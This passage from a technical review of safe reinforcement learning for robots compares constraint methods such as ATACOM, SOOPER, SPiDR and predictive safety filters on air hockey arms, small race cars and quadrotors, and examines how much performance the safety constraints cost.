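SAC's critic also gave inaccurate estimates for the real table, and training the policy on them would have quickly ruined it. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded 100 real shots and retrained the critic on them before changing the policy. They then trained both the critic and the policy on 3,000 more shots, while a second robot arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back. After every 500 shots, they tested the policy on another 100.

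| Controller | Success rate | Puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in simulation | 87% | 0.92 m/s |
| Same policy on the real table | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Policy after 3,000 real shots | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
| Planner on the real table | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

The simulated puck speed comes from Liu's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. The planner, an earlier controller from the same group, computes each stroke by optimisation.

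At the first test, after 500 shots, the policy performed worse than it had at the start. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which still needed more real data. A robot that learns on the job may therefore get worse before it improves, even if it violates no constraint. The largest constraint violation in the tests was close to zero.

The final success rate comes from a single training run. With 100 shots per test, its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, much less than the gain of 59 points. The learned policy gained much of its advantage over the planner on the right side of the table, because it adjusted to uneven airflow that pushed the puck off course and the planner did not.

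### What the constraints cost the arm

The learned policy's puck was 21% slower than the planner's, but this is weak evidence that the safety constraints reduced performance. The planner maximises speed, while the policy's reward included only a small bonus for it. In the last two tests, the policy's success rate rose as its puck speed fell slightly, so it seems to have given up some speed for accuracy. The policy was also no faster in simulation. The remaining difference between 71% and 87% reflects the *sim-to-real gap*, the performance a policy loses when it moves from a simulator to the physical system. The safety constraints don't explain this difference, since ATACOM was active in both cases.

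Measuring the performance unavoidably lost to the constraints would require training an unconstrained policy on the same task. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a similar simulated KUKA task, and SAC did not learn it at all without the constraints. They attribute this to the missing information about the constraints. ATACOM keeps the mallet at table height from the first step, whereas an unconstrained learner first has to discover that this is useful.

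Magliano and colleagues also simulated a simpler, flat arm with three joints, which allowed a cleaner comparison because SAC could learn the task without constraints. When the commands set joint speeds, the best policy was safe anyway, so the unavoidable performance loss was close to zero. When the commands set accelerations, unconstrained SAC kept breaking the limits, which improved its play. An improved version of ATACOM stayed safe and ended with similar performance, which suggests that the loss was small there too.

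### A wrong speed limit

An engineer rarely knows a robot's limits exactly. Liu and colleagues tested how ATACOM performs in the simulated KUKA task when it is given the wrong maximum joint speed. They trained five policies at each assumed limit (50%, 80%, 90%, 100%, 110%, 120% and 150% of the true one) and evaluated each policy on 1,000 shots.

Return, puck speed and success rate all rose with the assumed limit, and the share of training shots that broke a constraint generally rose too. An assumed limit that is too low makes ATACOM conservative, as in the example of the engineers who underestimated their robot's brakes. The arm can carry out every command, and the only loss is speed. If the assumed limit is too high, ATACOM sends commands the joints cannot follow, and the lower-level controller cuts them down to the true limit. The resulting motion differs from the one ATACOM calculated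 and can carry the mallet off the table surface or into a rail.

The policy earned the extra return above 100% partly by being less safe, so that return is not a sign that the true limit was too strict.

With the correct limit, 0.1% of shots still broke a constraint, mainly because the controller ran at 50 commands a second and did not follow its targets perfectly. An engineer who needs fewer violations could assume a slightly lower speed limit, which would slow the puck.

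### Comparison with a barrier-function filter

ATACOM is closely related to control barrier functions. With h = −k, its central equation becomes almost the same as the barrier inequality. However, a barrier filter changes the policy's action only when that action would break the inequality, while ATACOM starts to change it gradually, well before that point.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods under the same constraints on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. It had to follow a target along a figure of eight without touching the walls. ATACOM was safer during training and coped better with random disturbances. It also needed less computation per step, but this saved only about 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run, because the learning algorithm took up most of the time.

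This result favours ATACOM only under imperfect constraints. Liu and colleagues designed the quadrotor's constraints by hand and note that making them respect the motors' limits is hard. When no command can satisfy such a constraint, a barrier filter has no solution, while ATACOM still returns the closest command. Early, gradual correction also leaves more room for disturbances. A barrier function that accounted for the motors and disturbances might have done as well, and it would have changed fewer safe actions.

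### Letting the robot back away freely

ATACOM slows a robot as much when it moves away from a limit as when it approaches one. In the mallet example, a command to move away from the rail at 1 m/s produces only 0.22 m/s when the mallet is 10 cm from the rail. This is inefficient, because moving away is the safest thing the robot could do.

Magliano and colleagues fix this with *directional constraints*, in a version they call ATACOM-DC. After cancelling the drift, the controller calculates how the policy's action would change each k. If k would fall, the robot is moving away from that limit, so the controller ignores the constraint for that step. If k would rise, the controller slows the motion as before. A mallet 10 cm from the rail can then retreat at the full 1 m/s but still approaches at 0.22 m/s.

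Proving safety for an arm with many constraints takes a further argument, because the controller checks the policy's original action and then converts it into one that might move toward a limit the controller has just switched off. Magliano and colleagues assume that the conversion never reverses an action's direction, which holds for most robots if the engineers choose B carefully. Under that assumption and with an exact model, ATACOM-DC keeps the original safety guarantee.

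They trained both versions with 15 random seeds on the KUKA task, the flat arm and a quadrotor that had to avoid a large cylinder. ATACOM-DC learned faster on every task and generally finished with better performance. It broke more constraints in the first rounds of training, when it moved more freely, but later usually broke about as many as the original or fewer. The improvement was clearest on the KUKA task, where the arm hit the puck faster and scored more often. Its faster motion may also cause small violations, because the model leaves out motor torques.

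The new version's performance also depended less on β. When Magliano and colleagues chose a small β to keep the robot further from its limits, ATACOM-DC lost much less performance than the original. So a good part of the original's loss came from its slow retreat from the limits rather than from the wide safety margin itself. ATACOM-DC still slows safe approaches, however, and the team has not yet tried it on a real table.

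### Using the full speed of every joint

Some limits apply to the commands themselves. A motor can change its position command only by a certain amount per step, and a larger jump may trip its protection or damage the joint. For joint i the limit is

|aᵢ(t) − aᵢ(t−1)| ≤ δᵢ.

These limits differ between joints. On the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, the hips can change their commands 2.2 times as fast as the ankles. One earlier method, *spherical radial squashing*, keeps the change in all joints inside a ball whose radius is the smallest δ. This is safe, but it prevents every joint from changing its command faster than the slowest joint can.

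With two joints and limits of 0.2 and 0.5, the permitted changes form a rectangle with an area of 0.4. The ball is a circle of radius 0.2 with an area of about 0.13, so it excludes more than two thirds of the permitted changes. The excluded share grows quickly with the number of joints. With eight joints, four at each limit, the ball covers about 0.04% of the permitted volume.

Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, give each joint its own range. Their method, DD-SRad, converts the network's output uᵢ into

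aᵢ(t) = aᵢ(t−1) + Rᵢ · uᵢ/√(1 + uᵢ²),

where Rᵢ is δᵢ or the distance to the joint's end stop, whichever is smaller. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the command cannot break either limit. An output of 1 uses about 71% of the range, and an output of 3 uses 95%. Liao and colleagues prove that the method can get as close as desired to every permitted command, which means that it adds no conservatism.

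Cutting each command off at its limit would also reach every permitted command, but all outputs beyond the limit would then produce the same motion, the action aliasing described in the previous section. DD-SRad's smooth curve always gives the policy some signal to learn from, although the signal is weak for very large outputs. On a simulated four-legged robot with tight limits, DD-SRad achieved a return of 3,112 with SAC, compared with 1,998 for a version that cut commands off and 1,448 for the ball method. The cut-off version permits the same actions as DD-SRad, so its lower return comes from incomplete learning.

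Liao and colleagues write that DD-SRad matches an unconstrained upper bound, but their results tables contain only constrained methods. The closest they have to an unconstrained baseline is their second set of runs, which used much wider limits. The table gives DD-SRad's average return over five seeds, with SAC and with TD3, another standard learning algorithm.

| Simulated robot | SAC, wide limits | SAC, tight limits | TD3, wide limits | TD3, tight limits |
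|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Ant | 4,199 | 3,112 | 5,088 | 4,260 |
| Two-legged HalfCheetah | 5,925 | 4,290 | 6,650 | 4,329 |
| One-legged Hopper | 2,764 | 2,610 | 3,216 | 3,312 |

Tight limits reduced the HalfCheetah's return by 28% to 35% and the Ant's by 16% to 26%, but barely affected the Hopper's. These percentages are rough because results varied a lot between seeds. DD-SRad can output every permitted command, so the losses must come from the limits or from incomplete learning. The HalfCheetah probably lost the most because it runs with large, fast joint movements.

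A robot that obeys these limits can still be unsafe. In a more detailed simulation of the H1 on rough ground, DD-SRad never exceeded the joint limits, but the robot fell in 48.7% of its runs. That was the lowest rate among the six methods tested, and with the ball method the robot fell every time. DD-SRad also cannot handle limits that involve several joints at once, such as the height of a mallet, so it could supplement ATACOM but not replace it.

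### Safety and play in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge

ATACOM competed against very different approaches in a 2023 air hockey competition. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams programmed simulated KUKA arms to hit the puck into the goal, defend against shots and prepare the puck for a shot. The teams developed their controllers in an ideal simulator, and the organisers tested them in a modified version with disturbances, noisy measurements and gaps in puck tracking.

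Each task ran 1,000 times. A controller received 3 penalty points for every run in which the mallet left its permitted region, 2 for a joint angle beyond its limit, 1 for excessive joint speed and up to 2 for slow computation. The organisers counted a controller as deployable if it collected no more than 500 points on any task. The table shows selected entries and the penalty each received on its worst task. The overall score is a weighted average of the three success rates.

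| Entry | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Overall score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 66.2 | 341 |
| RL3_polimi | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 41.0 | 920 |
| SpaceR | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 34.4 | 221 |
| Organisers' planner | 12.8% | 25.4% | 66.3% | 28.5 | 352.5 |
| Organisers' ATACOM policy | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 27.8 | 33 |

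The ATACOM policy had a tenth of the winner's penalty points but well under half its score. Safety may not fully explain the lower score, because the winning team had built a specialised controller. It calculated the best strokes by optimisation and used learning mainly to predict the puck and choose the shooting angle quickly. The organisers' planner is a closer comparison. It scored about the same as the ATACOM policy overall but collected more than ten times the penalty points. The ATACOM policy was better at hitting and defending, while the planner was better at preparing.

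Good defending did not require many violations. RL3_polimi's defender stopped 61.6% of shots and collected only 1.5 penalty points, better than the ATACOM policy on both measures. The team's hitting skill, however, collected 920 penalty points. Liu, Günster and colleagues found that the hitting skill's hand-written rules, tuned automatically in the ideal simulator, failed under unfamiliar conditions. They conclude that policies trained with penalties can also be safe in familiar situations but fail badly elsewhere.

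In the tournament that followed, a team could lose a match on safety even if it scored more goals. Air-HocKIT outscored AJoy 52 to 2 in the first round but lost because it had 238.5 penalty points to AJoy's 40. A fault in the part of its program that switched between skills had caused the violations. After the team fixed it, Air-HocKIT beat AJoy 89 to 0 with 12 penalty points. Against GXU-LIPE, it scored eight goals in each round while its penalty points fell from 358 to 13. Removing the violations did not reduce its scoring because they were errors that had not helped it play.

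The organisers later ran the top three controllers on real arms, with an extra safety layer that checked each command and corrected the mallet's height. Every team played considerably worse than in simulation. The real system also had a delay of about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps, and the controllers needed retuning by hand, so it is unclear from the matches how much of the decline came from the safety layer.

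## Small race cars: starting from a cautious policy and racing near the limit

The air hockey arm relied on a fairly accurate model of its own joints. Such a model is harder to get for a race car, because tyres behave differently once they start to slide and commands reach the wheels late. One solution is to start the car with a slow, safe policy and let it learn to drive faster from its own data. In tests by Wendl, As and colleagues, a remote-controlled car that learned this way roughly doubled its reward while staying within a limit on collisions. In older experiments with safety filters on small race cars, lap times improved for some cars and worsened for others.

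### How SOOPER works

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm for robots that learn on real hardware. It starts from a *prior policy*, a cautious controller that comes from a simulator or recorded data. This is the fallback policy, and it also gives the learner a starting point that already solves the task, though slowly.

SOOPER then learns a model of the car from the car's own driving. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their predictions tend to differ more where the car has less driving data, so the spread of the predictions measures the model's uncertainty u.

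The algorithm uses this model to make a pessimistic estimate of future cost. Q_c(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a now and following the prior policy from then on, with a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

Q_c(s, a) = E[(c₀ + κu₀) + γ(c₁ + κu₁) + γ²(c₂ + κu₂) + …],

where the subscripts count steps from now and κ sets the degree of pessimism. The car also keeps a running tally of the cost it has collected since the start of the run. At step t it executes the learned policy's action only if

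c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗQ_c(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

Otherwise it takes the prior policy's action.

In an invented example without discounting, the limit d is 10 and the car has already collected a cost of 2 by brushing a tyre. The learned policy proposes steering through a narrow gap. The model predicts that this move, followed by the prior policy, would add a cost of 3, and the uncertainty penalty adds another 6. The total is 11, so the car switches to the prior policy and goes the long way round. Some episodes later, the car has gathered more data near the gap, and the penalty for the same move has dropped to 2. The total is now 7, so the car drives through. If the predicted cost of 3 was right from the start, the earlier detour was more cautious than the limit required.

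Between real runs, SOOPER improves the learned policy using runs simulated in the model. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior policy, and the learner receives as its final reward a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would still earn. Suppose the car has earned 10 units when it reaches the gap, and the prior policy would earn 40 more. A plan that triggers the switch there is worth 50. If a slightly wider line avoids the switch and earns 60, training will favour it. Once the gap is open, a plan worth 90 may become available. Because the simulated runs include the switch, ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the problem without a separate cost constraint.

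The practice reward also includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Without it, the car might never collect the data needed to show that the gap is safe.

The prior policy's skill at the task matters too. Wendl and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its prior policy had trained on. SOOPER learned much faster than an earlier method whose fallback was a hand-written braking rule, although both stayed within the cost limit. Policies that started from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

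### Why the switches become rarer

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the car's driving stays within the limit d in all episodes of learning. The δ allows for the chance that the model's error estimates are wrong. The proof also requires smooth dynamics, random noise of a known kind and a prior policy that meets the limit under every model consistent with the initial knowledge.

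A second theorem concerns *regret*, the return the car gives up during learning compared with the best safe policy:

R(N) = [J(safe) − J(π₁)] + … + [J(safe) − J(π_N)],

where πₙ is the policy the car follows in episode n, switches included. Wendl and colleagues prove that R(N) grows more slowly than N if the dynamics are simple enough to learn from limited data. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. In the terms used earlier, both conservatism and incomplete learning fade away, and only the unavoidable loss remains.

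The best safe policy meets the limit by definition, so the switching rule can reject its actions only because of the uncertainty penalty. As data accumulates, the penalty shrinks and the rejections stop. The practice runs also reduce rejections, because they teach the policy to avoid switches that lower its reward. In simulated tests on a race car and on a cart that balances a pole, the number of switches fell during training. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings from the practice runs, the policy kept accumulating high costs and did not reach the best safe performance. Zhang and colleagues' simulated car had a similar problem when they left the filter out of its training.

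### The test on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres lying on the floor as obstacles. Cameras tracked its position, and both the cameras and the motors introduced delays. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five random seeds, the car ended training with roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

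The team then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained without a simulator, using about ten minutes of real driving data (25,000 recorded steps). The car again improved on its prior policy and stayed within the limit.

The car earns reward for getting closer to the goal, plus 1 unit for every step it spends near the goal, so its reward is not proportional to its speed. In a hypothetical 200-step run, a car that arrives at step 120 collects about 80 of these bonus units. A car that arrives at step 40 takes a third of the time but collects about 160, only twice as many.

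The limit is also an expected-cost constraint, so it does not forbid collisions. Each step in which the car touches a tyre adds a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena adds a cost of 1. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so contact at 1 m/s adds a quarter of the cost of contact at 2 m/s. SOOPER enforces the limit more evenly than the usual constrained Markov decision process, because the running tally prevents the learned policy from using nine clean runs to offset a violent tenth. A single run can still exceed the limit, because the estimate of future cost is an average.

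The experiment does not show how much the constraint reduced performance, because the team did not train an unconstrained policy on the car. The baseline was the cautious prior policy, which was designed to be slow, so any competent learner should beat it. In simulation, the team compared SOOPER with other constrained methods. On five tasks, SOOPER met the limit throughout training and did at least as well as every baseline that also met it.

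### Making a cautious policy in a simulator

SOOPER needs a prior policy that is safe on the real car from the first run. A common way to prepare a policy for reality is *domain randomisation*, which trains it in simulators with different friction, mass or motor strength. This method usually limits the average cost across the simulators, which may not protect the real robot. If half the simulators produce a cost of 0 and half a cost of 20, the average meets a limit of 10, but a real car that resembles the second half will incur twice the permitted cost.

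As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty wherever the simulators disagree. At each step they run the same action in several simulators and calculate the variance v of the predicted next states. The policy then trains with the cost

c + λv,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This steers the policy away from manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on details the engineers do not know. Wendl and colleagues used this method to train the prior policies for their simulated tests.

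As and colleagues compared SPiDR with plain domain randomisation on two real robots. They ran five trials per policy on a race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car's task was the same drive around obstacles to a goal. The Go1 had to follow walking commands without moving any joint into the outer quarter of its range. On both robots, plain domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR met it in both.

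On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward. The policy from plain domain randomisation often overshot the goal, and the slower SPiDR policy did not. Here the reward gained by narrowing the sim-to-real gap outweighed the reward lost by driving more slowly. On the Go1, both policies lost a similar amount of reward when they moved from the simulator to the real robot. The SPiDR policy completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but it had trained without domain randomisation.

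Simpler remedies did not work on the car task. In a simulated test, As and colleagues widened the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit. They also tried training with stricter cost limits, including zero, but the real car still exceeded the true limit. With a limit of zero, the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A stricter limit also imposes the same extra caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate.

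Disagreement between simulators gives no warning of a physical effect that they all leave out. SPiDR's guarantee therefore holds only if λv is at least as large as the true modelling error. In one simulated test of such an omission, the policy trained on a car model without tyre forces and then drove a car that had them. SPiDR met the limit and the three other methods did not, which is encouraging, but a larger omission could still cause it to exceed the limit.

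The right λ also depends on the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it over successive real runs until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first runs should be safe but slow, and later runs should recover some of the lost performance.

### Requiring safety in every sampled model

SOOPER and SPiDR both turn uncertainty into an extra cost, and too large a penalty rules out good driving. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, replaces the penalty with a test. The algorithm draws M models of the car that fit the available information and accepts a policy only if its expected cost meets a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It also replaces SOOPER's exploration bonus, whose weight is hard to tune, with a requirement that each run visit enough uncertain states. The requirement has no effect if the policy that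 looks best already does this.

The proof works if at least one sampled model is close to the real car. Suppose a random sample is close enough with probability p. The chance that all M samples miss is (1 − p)ᴹ, so M must be large enough to push this below δ. The paper's lower bound on p is

p ≥ exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)),

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real dynamics depart from the initial guess, and φ grows as the required accuracy increases. The race car has seven state variables. With invented values of B = 1 and φ = 1, p could be as low as 0.003%, and the proof would need about 109,000 samples for 95% confidence. The version that ran on the car used five neural networks, and the paper states that the theorems do not cover it.

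The hardware test used the same type of car and task as SOOPER's, with an initial 25,000 steps of real driving, 75 learning episodes and three random seeds. The cost limit was 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres but not hard crashes. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that checked only the average of the five cost estimates began with the same data but had higher costs during training. Since both versions used the same car and learner, this is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty reduced the costs.

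In simulation, over 25 runs on each of five tasks, the new method met the cost limit in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. Part of SOOPER's remaining loss of reward was therefore avoidable. The hardware test did not include SOOPER or an unconstrained policy.

The optimality theorem covers only policies that the car can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. This limitation matters on obstacle courses. Suppose the starting policy passes a tyre on the left, but the fastest route passes it on the right. If every route in between hits the tyre hard, the theorem guarantees only the best route on the left.

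### Lap times with a safety filter

Racing is a harder test for a safety filter, because the fastest line runs close to the edge of the track and uses most of the tyres' grip. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) put a model predictive filter on a 1:28-scale car. The filter planned 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead, 80 times a second. Each plan ended in a state from which the car could safely follow the centre line.

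When a human driver deliberately steered towards the wall, the filter kept the car on the track. Tearle and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate an expert planner, with the filter active whenever the network drove. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round of training, when the network's steering commands would often have cut corners. By the fifth round, the filter made almost no major interventions, and the car followed a line close to the expert's.

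The paper gives no lap times and no comparison with an unfiltered car, so it shows that interventions can fade but not how much the filter reduced performance. The track limits were also soft constraints, which the filter could exceed at a penalty when it found no plan that met them. It therefore always had a command to send, but it could not strictly guarantee that the car would stay within the limits.

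Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a policy from scratch on a real 1:10-scale car and reported lap times in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*. They divided the track into a fine grid of positions and headings and used it to compute the safe set in advance. A filter, which they call a supervisor, predicted the result of each steering command. If the predicted state was outside the safe set, the filter steered the car back towards the centre line and the learner lost one point. This penalty was the learner's only reward signal.

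The car drove two training laps without crashing, in about 800 steps and ten minutes. The filter intervened often at first and rarely by the end. The team then removed the filter and compared the policy with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator.

| Real track | Policy | Distance driven | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training track, 2 m/s | Trained in simulation | 65.7 m | 35.5 s |
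| Training track, 2 m/s | Trained on the car with the filter | 61.6 m | 32.5 s |
| Second track, 1.5 m/s | Trained in simulation | 18.8 m | 12.8 s |
| Second track, 1.5 m/s | Trained on the car with the filter | 17.3 m | 10.1 s |

On the training track, the filter-trained policy was about 8% faster, mainly because it swerved less and drove a shorter distance. The time for the second track looks too short, since driving 17.3 m at 1.5 m/s should take 11.5 seconds. Either the car drove faster than its set speed or one of the numbers is wrong.

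Neither comparison isolates the effect of the filter, because the policies also differed in their reward and in where they trained. The one trained on the real car did not have to transfer from simulation. Evans and colleagues also report a comparison run entirely in simulation, where neither kind of policy has to transfer. On four scaled Formula 1 tracks, policies trained with the filter drove faster laps and crashed less often than conventionally trained ones. They had trained for 6,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the conventional policies. On the Monaco track, the filter-trained policies completed 95% of test laps and the conventional ones 70%. If laps are independent, a filter-trained policy would finish ten in a row about 60% of the time and a conventional one about 3%.

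Still, 5% of those laps ended in a crash, because the filter was active only during training. The speed was also fixed, so the policies could not trade speed for safety. If the car could have chosen its speed, a reward based only on avoiding interventions would not have encouraged it to drive faster.

A trade-off appeared once the speed could vary. *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing* (Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht, 2023) extended the filter to simulated racing at up to 6 m/s. Policies trained with the filter needed only 10,000 steps and completed more laps than the baseline, but their laps were slower. Some of the lost time may come from the filter's rule, which forbids sliding as well as crashing because a sliding car is hard to control. The rule is stricter than safety requires if a skilled driver could slide through a corner without leaving the track.

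Newer filters can account for sliding instead of ruling it out, but this requires more state variables, and a grid becomes impractical as their number grows. With 40 cells per metre and 41 headings, the 2022 filter already needed 65,600 grid points for every square metre of track. Adding a speed variable with 20 levels would require 1.3 million. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead trains a neural network to approximate the safe set for a seven-variable model of the same type of car, including its slip angle and speeds of up to 8 m/s. A policy with this filter completed a full lap without a collision. The network computes a safe action in about 2 milliseconds, compared with 39 for a method that searches for a plan at every step. At 8 m/s, the car travels less than 2 cm during the network's computation and about 31 cm during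 the search.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) extends the use of a learned safety filter from miniature cars to a drive-by-wire test vehicle with a motor in each wheel. The filter shared control of the vehicle as it raced on a closed course.

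## Quadrotors: filters during training, and races flown without them

A race car in trouble can usually brake to a standstill, but a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to keep flying and must tilt backwards before it can slow down. Researchers have dealt with this in two opposite ways. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, put a predictive filter on a small drone. Adding the filter only after training reduced the simulated drone's return by about 10%, and training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss. Racing teams train their drones in simulators, where crashes do no damage, and then fly them without a filter. These drones have beaten human champions but also crash regularly.

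### A filter the policy has never met

The simplest way to use a filter is to train the policy without it and switch it on at deployment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a task in which a drone follows a point moving along a figure of eight. They set the position limits 5% inside the edges of the figure, so a drone that followed the point perfectly would break the constraint.

A policy trained without the filter learns to fly right up to the edge. At deployment the filter stops it before it gets there, leaving the drone slower, at a different tilt or further behind the point than it usually was in training. The policy has little experience of such states, so its next command is often poor too and may trigger another intervention. A policy trained with the filter encounters these states many times and can learn to turn a little earlier.

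Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to training:

- **Filtered actions.** The filter checks every action during training, and the policy learns from the results of its filtered proposals, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments.
- **A correction penalty.** The reward includes the same kind of penalty on corrections that Markgraf and colleagues tested, with a weight α. A penalty for violations arrives only once the drone has crossed a limit, but this one arrives as soon as the policy proposes something unsafe.
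- **Safe resets.** Each training run starts from a random state, and some states within the limits are already hopeless, such as flying at 2 m/s toward a limit 10 cm away. If the filter can't find a safe plan from the starting state, the program draws another.

### What the filter cost in simulation

The team trained policies with PPO for a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, using five random seeds per method, and tested them from 100 safe starting states. The reward at each step was exp(−2e²), where e is the distance in metres to the moving point, so a perfect 250-step run would earn 250. The constraints also limited speed, tilt and rotation.

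For comparison, they trained policies without the filter, some with a penalty for each step in violation and some with no penalty. These runs continued after a violation, whereas Oh and colleagues' baseline had to stop at its first one. The policy with no penalty is therefore an unconstrained baseline.

| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
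|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, no policy broke a constraint in the tests. With it off, all of them did.

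Adding the filter only after training reduced the unconstrained policy's return by 21.9 units. Training with the filter recovered 13.9 of them, or 63%. The best filtered policy's return was about 6.5% below the best unfiltered policy's 229.0. The position limits can explain little of this gap, because a drone that stops 10 cm short of the target point still earns 98% of the reward for that step. The rest must come from the other limits, the filter's caution or incomplete learning. Such comparisons with policies that were free to break the constraints are rare.

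Training with the filter has a much smaller advantage over training with a well-chosen penalty. A policy trained with a violation penalty of 0.1 earned a return of 210.3 when run with a filter it had not trained with, less than 2% below the best result. That gap is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 14. The stronger argument for training with the filter is that it nearly eliminated violations during training.

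The policy with α = 1 depended heavily on its filter, and its return fell to 31.2 when the filter was removed. This would be a problem if the filter failed in mid-air, but not for a drone that always flies with the filter working. A larger α removed the dependence, but α = 100 also reduced the return by 12 units.

Policies that trained with filtered actions and safe resets also needed fewer steps. They reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than the standard policy, and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. However, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which made training steps about five times slower, so reaching 200 took roughly twice as long. The filter therefore lengthens training in a fast simulator, but it would shorten training on a real drone, where each step takes the same time with or without it. CPO, which learns under an expected-cost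 constraint, did not converge on these tasks.

The remaining 0.22% of violations occurred because the filter's limits were soft constraints, like those on Tearle and colleagues' race car.

### Flights on the real Crazyflie

For the hardware test, the team trained new policies in a more detailed simulator with randomised dynamics, then flew each one five times with the filter on. The drone had to complete two figures of eight in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375.

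| Training method | Return on the real drone | Constant tracking error with the same return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 42 cm |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 30 cm |
| Filter, correction penalty α = 1 | 316.1 | 29 cm |

Training with the filter improved the return by 20% over the policy with no penalty, a larger gain than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that this is because the filter was more cautious on the real drone, where its model was less accurate. It therefore changed the drone's behaviour more, which hurt a policy trained without it. Once again, training with a violation penalty instead achieved most of the gain. The penalty-trained policy also flew more smoothly than the policy with α = 1, whose commands changed 39% faster by the paper's measure.

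These policies learned only in simulation, so the flights did not test safe exploration on hardware. The filter's guarantee was also weaker than in theory. The largest measured model error was 0.127, but the team set the filter's error bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations, because the data contained many outliers. The paper reports no returns for unfiltered flights on the real drone, so the filter's total effect on performance there is unknown.

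### Racing without a filter

Drone racing shows what learned policies can do when nothing overrides them. The drones race through a series of gates, and a collision usually ends the run. In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots head to head (Kaufmann et al., 2023). It used a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning and reached about 22 m/s on an indoor track.

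In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won both the time trial and the contest between humans and AI at an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which had one camera and motion sensors, with no external tracking. A small neural network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained the network with PPO in a simple simulator and varied properties such as drag and motor response, mostly by 30–50%, so that it could cope with the real drone.

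The fastest run covered two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds, with a top speed of 28 m/s. In the knockout rounds, the Delft drone beat three human world champions. It finished the first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents recorded no time. Neither side recorded a time in the final. The fastest human time in these rounds was 19.14 seconds, in a heat between two pilots who both finished.

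*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a slower system that won podium places at the same event. Its top speed in the time trial was 43 km/h, whereas the Delft drone reached 102 km/h.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks and named each after its fastest time in seconds. The faster networks were less reliable. M23 finished 88% of its 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware faults or development work. M17, which won the time trial, finished five of seven. In both crashes, hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, which made the drone's estimate of its motion wrong. The team then replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded.

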